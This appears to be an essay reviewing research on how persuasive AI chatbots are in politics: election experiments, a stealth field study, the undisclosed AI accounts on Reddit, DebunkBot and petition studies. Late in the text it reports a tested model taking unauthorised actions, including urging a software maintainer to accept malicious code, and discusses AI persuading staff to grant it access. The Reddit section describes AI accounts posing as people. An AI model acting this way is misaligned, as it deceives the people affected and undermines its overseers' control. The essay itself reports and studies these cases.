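| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The AI that produced the Canadian and Polish gaps could use facts and personal information. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki AI pushed Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Removing the personal information in Poland made no significant difference.

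The AI changed intended votes in two ways, mostly winning over people who preferred the other candidate and mostly motivating its own candidate's supporters to turn out. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Even the American effects are larger than that, and larger than the near-zero effects of late campaign contact that revived the idea of "minimal effects". But campaign contact experiments measure effects on people going about their lives. Here, participants had agreed to take a survey and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They also heard no reply from the other side.

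About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, which would leave a gap of roughly one point between the two groups.

### Why American voters moved less

Stronger party identity is an obvious explanation for the difference between 3 points and 10. A reviewer for *Nature* raised it, along with the possibility that persuasion works differently in two-party and multi-party systems. The paper's peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, also contains Lin and colleagues' alternative explanation that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so the AI had less to add.

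American preferences were indeed more settled. The statistical model used by Lin and colleagues predicted 94% of the variation in final preferences in the United States, mostly from initial preferences, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. But opinions can be settled because people are loyal or because they are well informed, and these figures do not show which.

Neither the subject of the conversations nor a lack of room on the scale can be the main cause of the difference in results. Half of the American conversations were about personality, which was less persuasive than policy, but the estimates imply a gap of only about 3.8 points for the conversations about policy, still far below 10. American opponents had almost the whole scale to move along and moved by 4 points at most.

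A fourth experiment helps to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the subject. In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues recruited 501 people to discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Among the 99 who strongly opposed it, talking with an AI that argued in favour raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among strong supporters, an AI that argued against it lowered support by 5.6 points. Among people with less extreme views, support differed by 22.7 points depending on which AI they talked with.

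So Americans were not generally hard to persuade that autumn, and AI could produce large effects without the later models of 2025. Some of the people it persuaded held extreme views, so this is some of the better evidence that AI can shift a strongly held attitude when that attitude isn't a mark of party membership. But the change was fairly specific. The opponents' attitudes to cannabis legalization did not detectably change, much as the Arizona fact-check did not change wider beliefs about fraud.

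Voters had less party loyalty at stake in the ballot measure than in the presidential race, and they had probably heard fewer arguments about it. Kalla and Broockman used both factors to explain why campaign contact has weak effects in general elections. Identity may therefore explain part of the gap between countries, but a comparison of three elections cannot show how much. A better test would give people the same information about an unfamiliar candidate and randomly vary whether they also saw a party label.

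### A chatbot with a party label

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a similar test in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, but attached the label to the chatbot. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each participant discussed one of these views with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

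Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strong warning.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. The researchers selected people because they held a mistaken view, and some would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time even without a conversation. If so, persuasion accounted for less than the full 1.20, and the warning's reduction was a larger share of that smaller effect.

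The warning may have worked simply by lowering trust in the source, as the Bayesian account would predict. But the transcripts give some support to identity-protective cognition instead. People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest or dismissing the chatbot out of hand. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, and it fits Little and Nunnari's finding that arguing increases bias. Still, a fair-minded person might also question a suspect source more closely.

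If the warning worked by triggering party loyalty, it should have affected the most loyal people most. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that its effect did not differ significantly for strong partisans or for people who especially distrusted the other party. The warning also reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken view matched the person's own party line. These comparisons involve smaller groups and could miss a moderate difference, but they are more consistent with people distrusting the source than with people defending a partisan belief.

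Even with the strong warning, people's views moved more than two-thirds as much as they did without it, so mild distrust of a chatbot evidently does not stop it from persuading. But the participants had seen only one short message, and few people in the group without a warning had firm opinions about the chatbot's politics. Donald Trump has already called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have criticized it for racial and gender bias. If party leaders keep making such criticisms for years, AI could lose much of the advantage it gets from having no obvious political side.

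## Evidence from ordinary use, and how the risk is judged

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with an AI, so the results cannot show whether committed believers would start such a conversation by choice, continue it once it went against their views, or act on a changed opinion. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most of this research also leaves out whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. There is less evidence from ordinary use, and much of it is messier.

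### Eight weeks with a chatbot

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

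Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the open conversation would have moved people by 9 points and the stealth chatbot by less than one. On a policy question with two answers, the open conversation's effect was equivalent to 21 percentage points and the stealth chatbot's to 1.

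The open conversation shows that these people were not unusually hard to persuade. The stealth chatbot may have had so little effect because the topic rarely came up, or because passing remarks persuade less than a sustained argument. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations.

The result is better evidence about exposure than about identity. People can change their minds about an economic policy without losing friends, and they may seldom mention it to a chatbot. Someone devoted to a conspiracy theory might bring it up every day and hear many more counter-arguments, but they might also notice the pattern and switch to another chatbot. If the one-point effect is real, a company that produced it among all the users of a popular chatbot could still change the result of a close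 referendum.

### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people who did not know they were in an experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments between November 2024 and March 2025 without disclosing that an AI had written them. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and an LLM chose which one to publish.

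Neither the users nor the forum's moderators had consented. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made it public in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the study's leader received a formal warning. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and their preprint was taken down.

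The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which users of the forum award to comments that change their view. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the AI comments outperformed human ones. But a delta doesn't measure how far a view moved or whether the change lasted. Members of the forum also asked how the researchers could know that the users they persuaded were human. The most important limitation for judging the effect on committed believers is that everyone who posted an opinion had invited people to challenge it, which someone who would lose friends by changing their mind has little reason to do.

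Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, using an LLM to classify them and people to check samples of its work. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience, sometimes posing as a professional or as someone with trauma. It disagreed with or corrected the user in 93% and conceded something in 73%. It cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in about three-quarters. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority.

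Some of the Reddit accounts posed as members of a racial, religious or political group. If people resist facts mainly out of loyalty to their group, facts should persuade them more easily when they seem to come from a fellow member. The Reddit comments don't provide a test of this, because the released data don't show which version of the system wrote each one, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the AI wrote rather than which tactics worked.

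### Visitors to DebunkBot

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also put their conspiracy-debunking chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from its first four months, when the site had more than 30,000 visitors. Most left without finishing a conversation, and about a third of those who finished did not share their data. Dollman notes that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study.

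Among the rest, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the last figure reflects a backfire effect. Visitors could also treat the site as a game. It invited them to "test your beliefs against an AI", and some claimed to believe that birds aren't real.

The people who did not change are hard to interpret too. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to report complete certainty both before and after the conversation. These visitors might be the immovable believers that identity-protective cognition predicts, or they might be joking. Another 6% rated their belief at zero both times, so they had never believed the theory they discussed. The slider started at 50, so anyone who clicked through without touching it appeared uncertain and unmoved.

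The visitors were also unusual. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 68% of them, and only 11.5% were on the Republican side. More had a doctorate than had stopped at a high-school diploma, and many had come to the site because of news coverage. The data show that some people will debate a conspiracy theory with an AI without being paid, and that most of those who finish and share their data report less certainty. We can't tell from these data whether a committed believer would visit, or how much of the drop in certainty the conversation caused.

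### From opinions to actions

People can change their opinion in a survey without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and submit their name and email address.

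The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation behind it an average of 8p more from their bonus than a control group did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026 version), the study that pitted AI against elite debaters, also reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

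How much a version of the AI changed opinions did not reliably predict how many signatures it produced. The first petition experiment combined five models with three kinds of instruction, and across these 15 versions the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both were indistinguishable from zero. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

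These correlations are less decisive than they seem, because the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes it hard to find what predicts the differences. But Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who did. So even if a conversation softens a committed opponent's view, the opponent may not sign, donate or vote differently.

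This matters for interpreting the studies of conspiracy theories and candidates, because most of them measured ratings or intentions. It also means AI could affect politics without changing strongly held beliefs, by getting a party's existing supporters to do more. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were in a paid survey.

### Reach and attention

The main sceptical argument is that most people will never have these conversations. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that a message's impact on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as on its effect on each of them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

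Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, studied both steps. In one experiment, a conversation with Claude raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees available to state residents. Support was about 13 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and about 5 points higher five weeks later, but a three-minute video of a teacher worked just as well. In a second experiment, which covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The results were similar among people who had opposed the position at the start. Because these issues divide the American parties, this is modest evidence that a few minutes of chatbot conversation or video can move opponents.

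The researchers then ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot, because they assumed that it would keep all of its experimental effect in real life while the advertisements would keep only 1%. The 1% figure was the lowest of the estimates they collected from 12 experts. With the median estimate of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

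During the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns used AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or roughly two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

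Tadepalli also argues that the election results show no sign of AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence because polls can be wrong for many reasons, Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and an AI-generated video is quite different from a conversation in which an AI responds to a person's own reasons.

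The same essay points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five it described had gained traction with real audiences. These were early attempts, though, and nobody can count successful operations that remain undetected.

Tadepalli overstates the case in adding that people who agree to take part in such experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Many participants in the conspiracy studies were very certain, and some of the Republicans who doubted the 2020 election were firm deniers. Still, people who sign up to answer questions may be more willing to hear the opposing side than others who are equally certain. The people with the most to lose by changing their minds are probably the least likely to start the conversation, so the problem of reach may be worst for the beliefs that are hardest to change.

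Most of the sceptical case does not depend on whether AI can change committed believers' minds. If few people talk with a persuasive chatbot, it will have little effect on the public even if it persuades everyone who does. The exception is Simon's further claim that established views are hard to shift. The experiments suggest that such views do move only a limited amount, but the claim is wrong if it means they hardly move at all.

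### Superhuman persuasion

The people most worried about AI persuasion are thinking about future systems, so an uneventful election in 2026 does not refute them. Tadepalli quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...". In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", meaning overcome in a single encounter.

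The fear is partly about elections and democratic institutions and partly about human control over AI. A system that cannot yet do much in the world by itself could persuade people to act for it, perhaps by giving it access, running its code or ignoring a warning. It would need to persuade only a few people in the right jobs, not the wider public.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an attempt of this kind. In summer 2026, a model that AISI was testing on a cybersecurity challenge took actions nobody had authorised, including trying to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

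The maintainer's decision had little to do with party or religion. If the code had looked useful and the message had sounded sincere, the maintainer would not have lost any friends by accepting the code. We can therefore learn little about this danger from the experiments on committed believers, and evidence that partisans resist persuasion is no reason to worry less about it.

The sceptics' argument about reach is also weaker here. A software maintainer has to read messages from strangers who offer code, and an employee who works with an AI assistant all day is already paying attention to it. The eight-week experiment suggests that a chatbot has few opportunities to change a person's politics during casual use, but it did not test requests for help, money or access.

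Changing the result of a close election may not require changing strongly held beliefs, because it may be enough to persuade undecided voters or mobilize supporters who would otherwise stay at home. AISI also cites reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit more people, and such groups can look for people who are curious or unsure. AI can influence people who are undecided, since Costello and colleagues found that it could raise belief in conspiracy theories among those who were unsure about them.

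Whether AI can change committed believers matters more for larger claims about AI persuasion. If AI could quickly break people's attachment to a party or religion, whoever controlled it could reshape a society's politics, and any loyal group would be vulnerable. The hope that chatbots will draw people out of extremist movements depends on the same ability. So far, the experiments have shown partial changes in people's stated beliefs but haven't shown people leaving their groups.

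### What AI companies do about it

AI companies have treated persuasion risk differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. In its original framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main risk categories and rated its o1 model "medium risk" for it. Chen and colleagues object that this rating relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which rarely matches how much messages change people's minds.

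In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks. The revised framework focused on capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make biological weapons. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including investigating influence operations and limiting the use of its products for political campaigning.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but set no threshold for them because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

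DeepMind's threshold does not depend on whose beliefs change. A model could reach it by misleading undecided voters or a few officials, without persuading any committed partisans.
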